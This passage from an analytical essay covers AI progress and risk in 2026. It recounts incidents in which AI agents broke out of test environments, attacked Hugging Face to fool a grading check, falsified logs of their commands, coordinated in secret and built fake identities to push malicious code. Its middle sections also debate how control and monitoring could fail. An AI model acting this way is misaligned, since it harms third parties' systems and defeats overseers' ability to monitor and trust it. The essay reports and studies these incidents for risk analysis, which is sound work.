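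The Leiden Declaration does well on this test. It argued in June, three months before the Navier–Stokes proof, that mathematics was a poor measure of general reasoning, and it explained why. A signatory who repeats the point now is therefore not changing standards in response to the proof.

Mark Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, goes further and argues that moving the goalposts is part of a mathematician's job. He writes that if someone invented alchemy, nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating when the price of gold collapsed later that day. Likewise, mathematicians can reasonably value proofs less once machines can produce them in bulk. This is a good reason to change what mathematicians reward, but not to lower one's estimate of what AI can do, because the machines can produce the proofs however much mathematicians value them.

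A standard set in advance makes these cases easy to tell apart. In March 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt mocked grand predictions about AI, and the discussion led to a bet on whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that he conceded in 2026. Buzzard's four criteria served as such a standard for the Riemann proof. He had published them eight days earlier, so nobody could say that the Lean community had chosen its checks to make the proof pass. Anyone who still rejected the proof would have had to explain which of the four was inadequate.

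A useful standard includes a date, a measurable result and the conclusion its author will draw from each outcome. A sceptic might write today that they will accept that the skills behind the proofs carry over to ordinary paid work if an AI agent passes 80% of the Remote Labor Index by the end of 2027, and that they will keep their doubts if the best score is still below 50%. People who are alarmed can do the same. Aaronson mentioned in November that many of the smartest people he knows expect AI to start improving itself, and the known world to end, within 12 to 18 months. Those people could write down now what they will conclude if neither has happened by the end of May 2028.

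## AI agents that acted outside their limits in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into another company's systems. Agents breaking out of containment was one of the two warning signs that Aaronson recalls from 2006. By October, developers, government testers and independent researchers had found several more cases of agents interfering with real websites. Few people deny that these incidents happened. The disagreement is about whether the cause was a dangerous tendency in AI agents or carelessness by the people who ran them.

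### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI tested how well its models could break into software. It ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research later investigated at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without permission and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

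The agents attacked because they were wrong about how OpenAI would mark the test. Within four hours of setting up their message board, they had a way to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the benchmark's published description, which mentions a check on how an agent got its answer. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score".

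The agents reached some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and took credentials for its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that they altered the company's public models, but the company had to rebuild servers and replace credentials. The agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset, used four accounts on other online services, and took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the 17,600 recorded actions failed. A Hugging Face employee also noticed that whenever the agents issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result.

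When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had done it, and it said so publicly the following day.

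### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, had its own incident later that month. It ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions in ten of those runs, 17 by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an agent on GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake online identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to other people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

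Agents took unauthorised actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These rates are a rough guide at best. A single agent took most of the actions during one long effort, and the runs were not independent because later agents reused accounts left by earlier ones.

AISI had given these agents internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters to see what the models could do, so the agents had not escaped from anything. Its security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI published its account about a week later.

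### The German wiki

In May, agents began misusing DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers, though the public did not hear of it until September. According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, agents started posting lists of links there on 24 May, and a moderator removed them in early June. In the week from 16 June, agents made about 13,000 edits. When the moderator began deleting pages again, the agents made backup copies. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst in early July.

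Researchers from the nonprofit Nightingale found the pages in late August and shared them with Reuters. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter) describes agents trading advice on how to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. Nobody knows how many agents took part. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (Ars Technica, 2026) counts 3,700 names, but the agents chose their own names, and one agent could have used several.

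Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks. The company confirmed it only after the story appeared, and denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the European Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when.

The known harm, thousands of unwanted edits and the work of removing them, was small, and what the agents were doing at the time matters more. The name of one backup page refers to American construction wages, which suggests that at least some of the agents had ordinary research tasks, although Ars Technica thought OpenAI was probably testing their hacking ability. They had permission to use the web (Fortune, 2026), but presumably not to write on other people's sites.

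Volunteers have since found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most of these finds are small and unconfirmed, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), and nobody has linked the activity on most of the sites to a particular company.

### Claude and the police tip

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained access to real systems without permission during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company said that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic also reviewed its internal tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports no case in which a model broke through the boundary of its test environment to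 reach outside systems, though models had used gaps left by wrong settings.

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes further cases. During tests and the company's own work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

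In July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. In the dispute that followed, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, October 2026).

### What surprised one of the investigators

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack, had spent years studying how AI systems might escape human control. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (August 2026), she lists five things she was wrong about when she started.

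She had assumed a few agents had broken out separately, or that one agent had started several others. She also thought reports of agents "leaving notes" for each other might be garbled. Instead she found about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, sent in less than a week. She had also wrongly thought the agents were trying to steal the answers.

Another surprise was that some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. The last surprise was that other agents looked for ways to falsify the logs of what they had done. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The investigators found only small, obvious trials, but more careful ones would have been harder to spot.

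Cotra's list compares these findings with what she had believed a few weeks earlier about an event that was already over, so it is not a record of failed forecasts. Part of her surprise came from how little OpenAI had disclosed, though its first statement (OpenAI, 2026) did say that the agents were after the test's solutions. But another specialist was also surprised. Platformer quotes Mowshowitz as writing that readers would have dismissed the same events in a short story as "too on the nose".

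### Ability and disposition

Being surprised by what agents can do is different from being surprised by what they are inclined to do. The Hugging Face attack took considerable ability, since the agents found and combined previously unknown flaws in real software. But this was not far from what people expected. Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting", and the AI Digest participants had underestimated scores on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench by only 20 percentage points.

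The agents' disposition was a bigger surprise. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario and the report on the wiki, told Axios, "We undersold how misaligned AIs would be this early." AI 2027 predicted faster progress in capabilities than occurred, so unexpectedly fast progress cannot explain the surprise. Nobody can measure this surprise in bits, because most questions in the big forecasting contests were about scores, dates and revenue, and hardly any were about how agents would behave.

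Two of OpenAI's findings show that disposition can vary while ability stays the same. Some agents found the message board and refused to take part. One wrote in its reasoning that the activity was "clearly infrastructure hacking" and that "we should not". OpenAI also repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that the tendency to break into its systems could fall more than a hundredfold. The Philadelphia case also shows that disposition matters separately from ability, because sending a false tip takes almost no ability.

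OpenAI attributes this tendency partly to training. Attempts to probe the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and training sometimes rewarded them. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common, probably because OpenAI trains agents to work in teams on other tasks. Researchers have known for at least a decade that AI systems will exploit faults in how people score them, but the scale and the cooperation between agents with separate tasks were new.

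### A warning of worse to come

In the cases of cheating that were publicly known six months earlier, a single agent would typically alter a test so that it passed. Compared with those cases, Cotra says, the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could then weaken the monitoring meant to catch them and bring in newer models, while the company handed them more and more of its work. Because such agents might also be better at hiding what they had done, she fears that this incident "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get" (Patel, 2026, *Ajeya Cotra*).

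Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worries most about cooperation among AI agents. In *Import AI 471* (2026), he argues that people have historically been bad at coordinating and at sacrificing themselves for a group, and that AI agents may be much faster and better at both. A week later, after the wiki story, he suggested in *Import AI 472* (2026) that "maybe agent escapes are the new normal".

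The agents' persistence and cooperation fit this reading well. OpenAI unknowingly erased an earlier message board when it rebuilt the affected system in early July, and agents set up another within days. More than 90% of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack took part in it, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task.

Other facts fit less well. The agents often got in each other's way, and some ignored requests to pause. They put enormous effort into deceiving a scoring program, but Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Cotra's 50% is also an impression rather than a measurement. Nobody knows how far these agents were from a takeover, and the remaining steps could be much harder than the ones they managed.

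The evidence for selflessness and teamwork also depends heavily on an AI's reading of the transcripts. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part, do most of the reading. They warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated or described their reasoning too charitably. The message counts are fairly reliable, more so than the descriptions of the agents' motives.

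### The word "rogue"

Glyn Moody, a technology writer, objects to the language of most of this coverage. In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Moody calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but tends to obscure important issues. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a similar argument in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says. She thinks talk of AI going rogue can hide the human decisions that made an incident possible. She is more worried about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm.

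The test conditions support this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the benchmark's makers think that roughly 30% to 40% are impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI had trained its agents to persist, then gave some of them impossible problems, a lot of computing time and no good way to give up. AISI made a similar mistake. In some of its runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the task.

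Bad tasks do not explain all of this behaviour. OpenAI's instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw in the target program, so nobody had asked them to hack Hugging Face. Some of AISI's agents went beyond their task even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. It is also hard to describe sending the police a false tip as following instructions. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, told Scientific American that agents from several developers have behaved in this way, and that the developers still cannot prevent it despite "multibillion-dollar incentives" to do so.

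Some of this disagreement is about what "rogue" means. The word describes the agents well if it means acting outside the limits that people set. There is much weaker evidence that they turned against their makers to pursue their own aims, because most of what they did began as an attempt to complete an assigned task. Some agents did drift from their tasks to work for what they called the "swarm" or "collective", but OpenAI's team training may explain this without assuming they felt loyal to the group. Hugging Face would have had to rebuild its servers whatever the explanation.

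### Negligence and marketing

Other critics blame the companies. At a briefing reported in SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026), the AI researcher Ramón López de Mántaras said of warnings about AI in general, "There is marketing, there is distraction and there is an attempt to shirk responsibility." He argued that giving models human qualities makes them look more advanced and powerful to investors and customers. Senén Barro, who directs an AI research centre in Santiago de Compostela, saw no basis for claims of imminent existential risk and thought the leading companies were the ones getting out of control.

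The evidence of negligence is strong, and much of it comes from OpenAI. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet and using a message board, but the managers who handled the system failure in early July did not know how important this was. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. OpenAI already had software that monitors agents' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI had different causes but shared the failure of testing without monitoring.

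Negligence explains why the agents had the opportunity and why nobody stopped them sooner, but not why they invented fake people to get malicious code approved. Ordinary software does not do this when someone leaves it connected to the internet by mistake.

People suspected almost at once that the incidents were a publicity stunt. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators raised the possibility, and Martin Alderson asked in the title of a post, linked by Willison (2026), whether this was the first runaway AI agent or "a very bad marketing stunt". OpenAI's language gave them some reason for suspicion. In its first statement, OpenAI in effect admitted that it had lost control of its models, but it also described the incident as "involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities".

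Marketing is a poor explanation for these events. Hugging Face discovered the attack, reported it to law enforcement, and announced it before anyone knew that OpenAI was involved. AISI has no product to sell. OpenAI kept quiet about the wiki until journalists published the story. It also paused some of its training because of the Hugging Face attack.

López de Mántaras's point about responsibility is harder to dismiss. OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation, which covered the agents' behaviour but not the company's safeguards or the break-in to its own systems. The AI researcher David Krueger told Nolan that groups such as METR depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access. The investigators took no payment and published much that embarrassed the company, but most of what the public knows about OpenAI's mistakes comes from OpenAI.

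Blaming the companies is compatible with sharing Cotra's alarm, though people who blame them often present the two as alternatives. OpenAI took a week to discover that hundreds of its agents had attacked another company, even though those agents made little effort to hide from people. A company that careless would have trouble catching agents that did try to hide.

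## What a surprise should change in estimates of risk from agents

The more a result surprises someone, the more they should change their estimate of the risk from AI agents, but the size of the surprise doesn't determine how high the estimate should be. For example, people who expected the progress of 2026 may be the most worried about it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose AI progress will be either fast or slow. An impressive result, such as an agent breaking into a well-defended network by itself, has a 50% chance of appearing this year if progress is fast and a 2% chance if it is slow. Serious harm from agents has a 10% chance if progress is fast and a 1% chance if it is slow.

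A sceptic gives fast progress a 20% chance, and puts the risk at 10% if progress is fast and 1% if it is not. The sceptic's overall risk estimate is therefore 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1%, or 2.8%. The result has a 50% chance of appearing if progress is fast and a 2% chance if it is not, so the overall chance of seeing it is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 2%, or 11.6%. Fast progress accounts for 10 of those 11.6 points. If the result appears, the sceptic should raise the chance of fast progress to 10/11.6, or 86%, and the risk estimate to 8.8%.

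| Person | Chance of fast progress, before and after | Risk estimate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 20%, then 86% | 2.8%, then 8.8% |
| Alarmed colleague | 90%, then 99.6% | 9.1%, then 10.0% |
| Critic who thinks the report would appear either way | 20%, then 20% | 2.8%, then 2.8% |

The result has a surprisal of 3.1 bits for the sceptic and 1.1 bits for the alarmed colleague. The colleague's estimate rises by less than a percentage point, but the colleague was already more worried than the sceptic and remains so after the result.

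The critic who calls the result hype is being consistent, but has to believe that the report was just as likely to appear whether progress was fast or slow. Someone with milder doubts should still change their estimate somewhat. For example, someone who starts with a 20% probability that progress is fast, and thinks companies would publish such a report a quarter of the time even if progress was slow, should raise their risk estimate to 4%. A proof that anyone can check in Lean is also much harder to doubt than a private demonstration.

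All three people agree that the risk is 10% if progress is fast, so no result about capability could push their estimates above 10%. Someone who thought the risk was 1% at either speed would not change their estimate at all. Much of the dispute is about how high the risk is at each speed, which is why people can watch the same results for years without agreeing.

### From capability to harm

An agent with a dangerous ability, such as being able to shut down part of a power grid, does no harm unless several other conditions also hold.

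- It must have the disposition to do it, perhaps because someone asked or because a blackout would help it finish another task.
- It must have access, such as a password or a network connection to the grid's controls.
- It must act on a large enough scale. One town without power for an hour is a nuisance, but a hundred cities without power for a week would be a disaster.
- The safeguards must fail, including the monitoring that should catch the agent and the engineers who should be able to stop it.

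Suppose the ability has a 50% chance of existing next year. If it does, the agent has a 20% chance of being disposed to use it, then a 50% chance of getting access on a large scale, and then a 20% chance of getting past the safeguards. The risk is the product of these numbers, 1%. If a surprising result shows that the ability already exists, the risk doubles to 2%.

But more capable agents may also be better at getting past safeguards. If they succeed half the time instead of a fifth of the time, the risk is 5%. The estimate therefore depends a good deal on whether a gain in capability changes the other conditions, and so do the main arguments about control.

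Disposition is the hardest condition to measure. In a lecture reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Paul Christiano said that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them, and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. If a badly disposed model would behave well in a test, a good result is little evidence of its disposition, just as the report in the worked example gives the critic little evidence. Tests can still reveal bad behaviour, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test at the time.

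### Where each side sees the danger

An unreliable AI agent can do harm without any hostile purpose if people give it access and trust it, so unreliability is not the reassurance that people sometimes take it to be. For example, an agent that handles 10,000 prescriptions a day and gets 99.9% of them right still makes ten mistakes a day.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a case that predates current agents. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly "predicting" cases that doctors had already spotted. Narayanan and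 Kapoor have since co-written a paper that proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026).

In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, written with Nobel Suhendra, Archer (2026) also attributes the danger to a weakness. Archer describes language models as "plot extenders", which carry a plan forward but can't assess whether it still makes sense. On this view, the Hugging Face attack shows the limits of the agents' intelligence rather than any intention to rebel. This explanation fits fairly well with the agents that broke into a company for no gain in score. It fits less well with the agents that found the same message board and refused to join in, since they do seem to have questioned the plan. An agent may also be more dangerous because it can't tell when a plan has become absurd.

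Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more concerned that some humans will use AI to oppress, hurt and kill others. The agent's disposition hardly matters to this risk, because the bad intention is its user's. Greater capability would make this risk worse too, so the argument is no reason to worry less about fast progress.

Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* takes the most dismissive view, that the danger is largely invented. It calls human extinction by AI a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. That could be a fair complaint about how companies talk, but it would be a reason to expect little harm only if it showed that one of the conditions for harm is missing. The incidents of 2026 have made it harder to argue that agents lack either the ability or the disposition to break into other people's systems.

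### Whether people can keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. Their argument for calm depends on separating capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People worry that a system will become more capable, gain power as a result, and then escape human control. Many AI safety researchers assume that nobody can stop a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to give it good aims, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit its power.

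They recommend methods that engineers already use in other fields, rather than having a person approve everything an AI system does. Requiring approval for everything would cancel most of the benefit, and the person would soon be approving things without reading them.

- Under the rule of least privilege, a system gets access only to what its current task requires.
- Circuit breakers stop a system automatically when it crosses a set limit.
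- Important actions are reversible, so that people can undo a mistake.
- Simpler and more reliable AI systems watch over more capable ones.

They also expect organisations to trust AI systems with important decisions only after those systems have done well with less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Market pressure should help, because customers avoid products that fail. They note that Waymo, which had a strong safety culture, came out ahead among self-driving car companies, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

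The events of 2026 were a hard test of this argument. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model. They also concede that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity, because they gave too little weight to how uneven its abilities are.

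The second concession is the most damaging. If organisations test a system in harmless settings to learn what it is like, the tests themselves have to be safe, and the tests in July were not.

Kapoor and Narayanan still say that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The evidence supports them, since OpenAI had monitoring software and did not run it on those tests. But they now say that controlling agents is not a solved problem, and that companies can keep control as agents improve only if they invest enough in it. This is more demanding than their 2025 claim that staying in control would require no technical breakthroughs or drastic policies. They still think companies would do more good by spending extra money on control than on giving models better aims.

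They also think the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis. The bad behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were poor at hiding what they did, so society had time to react. That is a reasonable reading of the cases we know about, but agents that hid successfully would not be among them, so the known cases will always make agents look worse at hiding than they are.

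The comparison with self-driving cars is also weaker than it looks, because harm done by agents on the internet can be much harder to trace to a company than a car crash. Hugging Face, for example, could not tell whose agents had attacked it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves explain that markets failed to make social media safer partly because its harms were similarly hard to trace to a particular product.

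The argument also depends on AI not becoming much more capable than people who use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor made this testable by predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. Clearly beating teams would refute the prediction, but only equalling the best humans would not. Narayanan and Kapoor meant the prediction to hold for the foreseeable future, and it is in doubt after a year and a half.

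*AI as profoundly abnormal technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, argues that control is not enough for systems with bad aims. Its reason is that, as in the power-grid example, safeguards that stop today's agents may not stop next year's more capable ones, and the company may not find out in time. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that safeguards can improve too, with help from AI. Neither side has evidence about agents much more capable than today's, so this part of the disagreement remains open.

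### Risks that might be zero

Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by badly aligned AI "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid's course was already set, and further measurements settled whether it would hit. The chance of nuclear war is different because no measurement can settle how future leaders will behave.

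This distinction is useful and is a strong reason to do research, but it is a poor reason to ignore the risk in the meantime. If someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be zero or 10%, their estimate for now is 5%. Astronomers did not ignore the asteroid YR4 while they waited for better measurements. They can also determine an asteroid's path years in advance, whereas the evidence that settles whether very capable AI systems are safe may come only after someone has built them.

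*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to a different step, in which Narayanan and Kapoor go from the claim that AI's effects will arrive gradually to the claim that AI resembles past technologies, and from there to familiar means of control. Gradual arrival would give people more time to build safeguards, but it would not show that familiar safeguards are enough. The essay still grants that their policy conclusions may be right for other reasons.

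### Speed and direction

Williams splits the view that superintelligence is close into three predictions: AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world within years. Each prediction covers the direction of change as well as its speed and scale. Responsible sceptics, among whom Williams counts Narayanan, doubt the speed and scale rather than the direction.

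One of Williams's reasons for doubt is that crazy things rarely happen, and the largest and fastest transformation in history would be very crazy. The prediction should therefore start with a low probability, before anyone looks at the evidence.

A low starting estimate is reasonable, but it means the sceptic must change their mind more later. Suppose a sceptic in the worked example had given fast progress only a 5% chance. The result would raise that chance to 57% and more than quadruple the risk estimate, from about 1.5% to 6.1%. A sceptic who started low and has barely changed their estimate since 2022 needs some other reason for this, such as doubts about the evidence or about whether capability leads to harm.

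If the alarmed are right about the direction of AI progress but not its speed, people will have more time to act. Slower progress would merely postpone the danger if they did nothing with that time, but the experts on the LEAP forecasting panel seem to expect them to use it. These experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe by the end of the century at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists said that fast progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. On that view, the speed of progress affects the total risk, so sceptics of rapid progress have good reason to be calmer if they are right. Williams adds that the chance that they are wrong should weigh heavily in decisions that affect everyone.

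### Christiano's warning

Christiano gave the starkest recent warning over three evenings in Toronto in November 2026. He runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making AI systems do what people intend, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover, he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that a person could no more stop them than stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible.

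According to Wells's subheading, Christiano said that AI will probably kill most of us, but the quotations don't go that far. Christiano said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, and the most likely of many causes can still have a probability below 50%. He also treated mass death as a likely but not certain consequence of a takeover.

In an interview published by Patel (2026), Paul Christiano described the danger over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also put the chance that companies will build superintelligence within that year at about one in three if they don't slow down. If nearly all the danger comes from superintelligence, these two figures imply that building it would lead to a takeover within the year at least 30% of the time. The share is probably higher, because the 10% allows for a slowdown and the one in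 three does not.

So Christiano's estimate is high partly because he expects very capable systems soon, and partly because he thinks the other conditions for harm are likely to hold. He considers disposition a serious problem. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his worry that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. He told Patel that no single current approach is more likely than not to keep superintelligence under control.

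He also thinks the safeguards are weak. A company that built a dangerous system and decided not to release it might still have it stolen, and its managers might not notice problems in time. He said in Toronto that even a government that tried to intervene could struggle, because AI systems could recruit human allies and confuse the public about who was to blame.

Christiano does not seem to have the motive that Ball attributes to the industry. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants AI companies to stop their work on better algorithms immediately, which would cost OpenAI a great deal. Even if he is sincere, his numbers could be wrong, because they are one expert's judgement and he did not derive them from a model that others can check. He also said that recent events were "roughly the things we might expect to see shortly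 before something really bad", but they support that worry only to the extent that we would be less likely to see them if nothing bad were coming. Careless companies and badly designed tests would have produced some of the same incidents.

Another year without a takeover would be only weak evidence about the risk. It would favor someone who gave a takeover almost no chance over someone who gave it 10% by only about 1.1 to 1. The forecast of superintelligence is easier to test. If companies keep going at full speed and have not built it by November 2027, that will favor someone who gave it a 1% chance over Christiano, who gave it one in three, by about 1.5 to 1.

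### What the forecasting panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts the LEAP panel made in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a major harm event, defined as at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the general public 35%. If such an event does happen, experts and superforecasters both thought it had an even chance of coming by 2035 and a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. For the experts, this implies an overall chance of roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

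Participants most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. AI can introduce errors without having a bad disposition, so people who stress the unreliability of agents share a concern with forecasters. Superforecasters had been more cautious than experts about AI's capabilities, but they gave a higher chance of harm.

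Expectations of a global catastrophe were far lower. The table gives the median expert's probability that AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The last row, from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), gives answers to a similar question from a group of four AI models.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
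| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, overall | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Moving from slow to rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than 12 for 2030. Speed matters much less for some other harms. The experts expected Americans to report $70 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if progress is rapid, 52% more than the $46 billion they expected if it is slow.

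The table also shows roughly how much a surprise about the speed of progress could change an estimate of risk. An expert who held the median views and became certain of rapid progress would raise their estimate for 2050 from 2% to 5%. Many experts on the panel should probably raise their estimates somewhat, because in the previous survey they expected general AI around 2050 and much slower growth in time horizons than has since occurred. But even if they became certain of rapid progress, their estimates would remain far below Christiano's.

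The institute also asked each AI model to suppose a modest surprise, with the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index landing at the 75th percentile of the model's own forecast for March 2027. The group's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 then rose modestly, by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. Alexander cautions that nobody yet knows how good AI is at such conditional forecasts, so the factor is better treated as an illustration than as a measurement.

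The models' estimate of the chance of a catastrophe in the next 12 months was 0.01%, a thousandth of Christiano's estimate for a takeover. The two events differ, since AI systems could take over without killing a tenth of humanity. But even if only one takeover in ten killed that many people, Christiano's estimate would imply a risk 100 times higher than the models' estimate.

Another panel sounds much more alarmed than LEAP. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Part of the difference comes from the study's definition of catastrophe, which, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, was more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy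 or privacy.

How much disagreement remains depends on how far the risks overlap. The chance that at least one of the 18 risks would turn catastrophic would be at least 85% if they were independent, but could be as low as 10% if they would all happen together or not at all. The lower figure is compatible with LEAP's 16% for a major harm event by 2031. Headlines about such surveys are hard to compare without knowing how each survey defines the harm.

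### Do better forecasters worry more?

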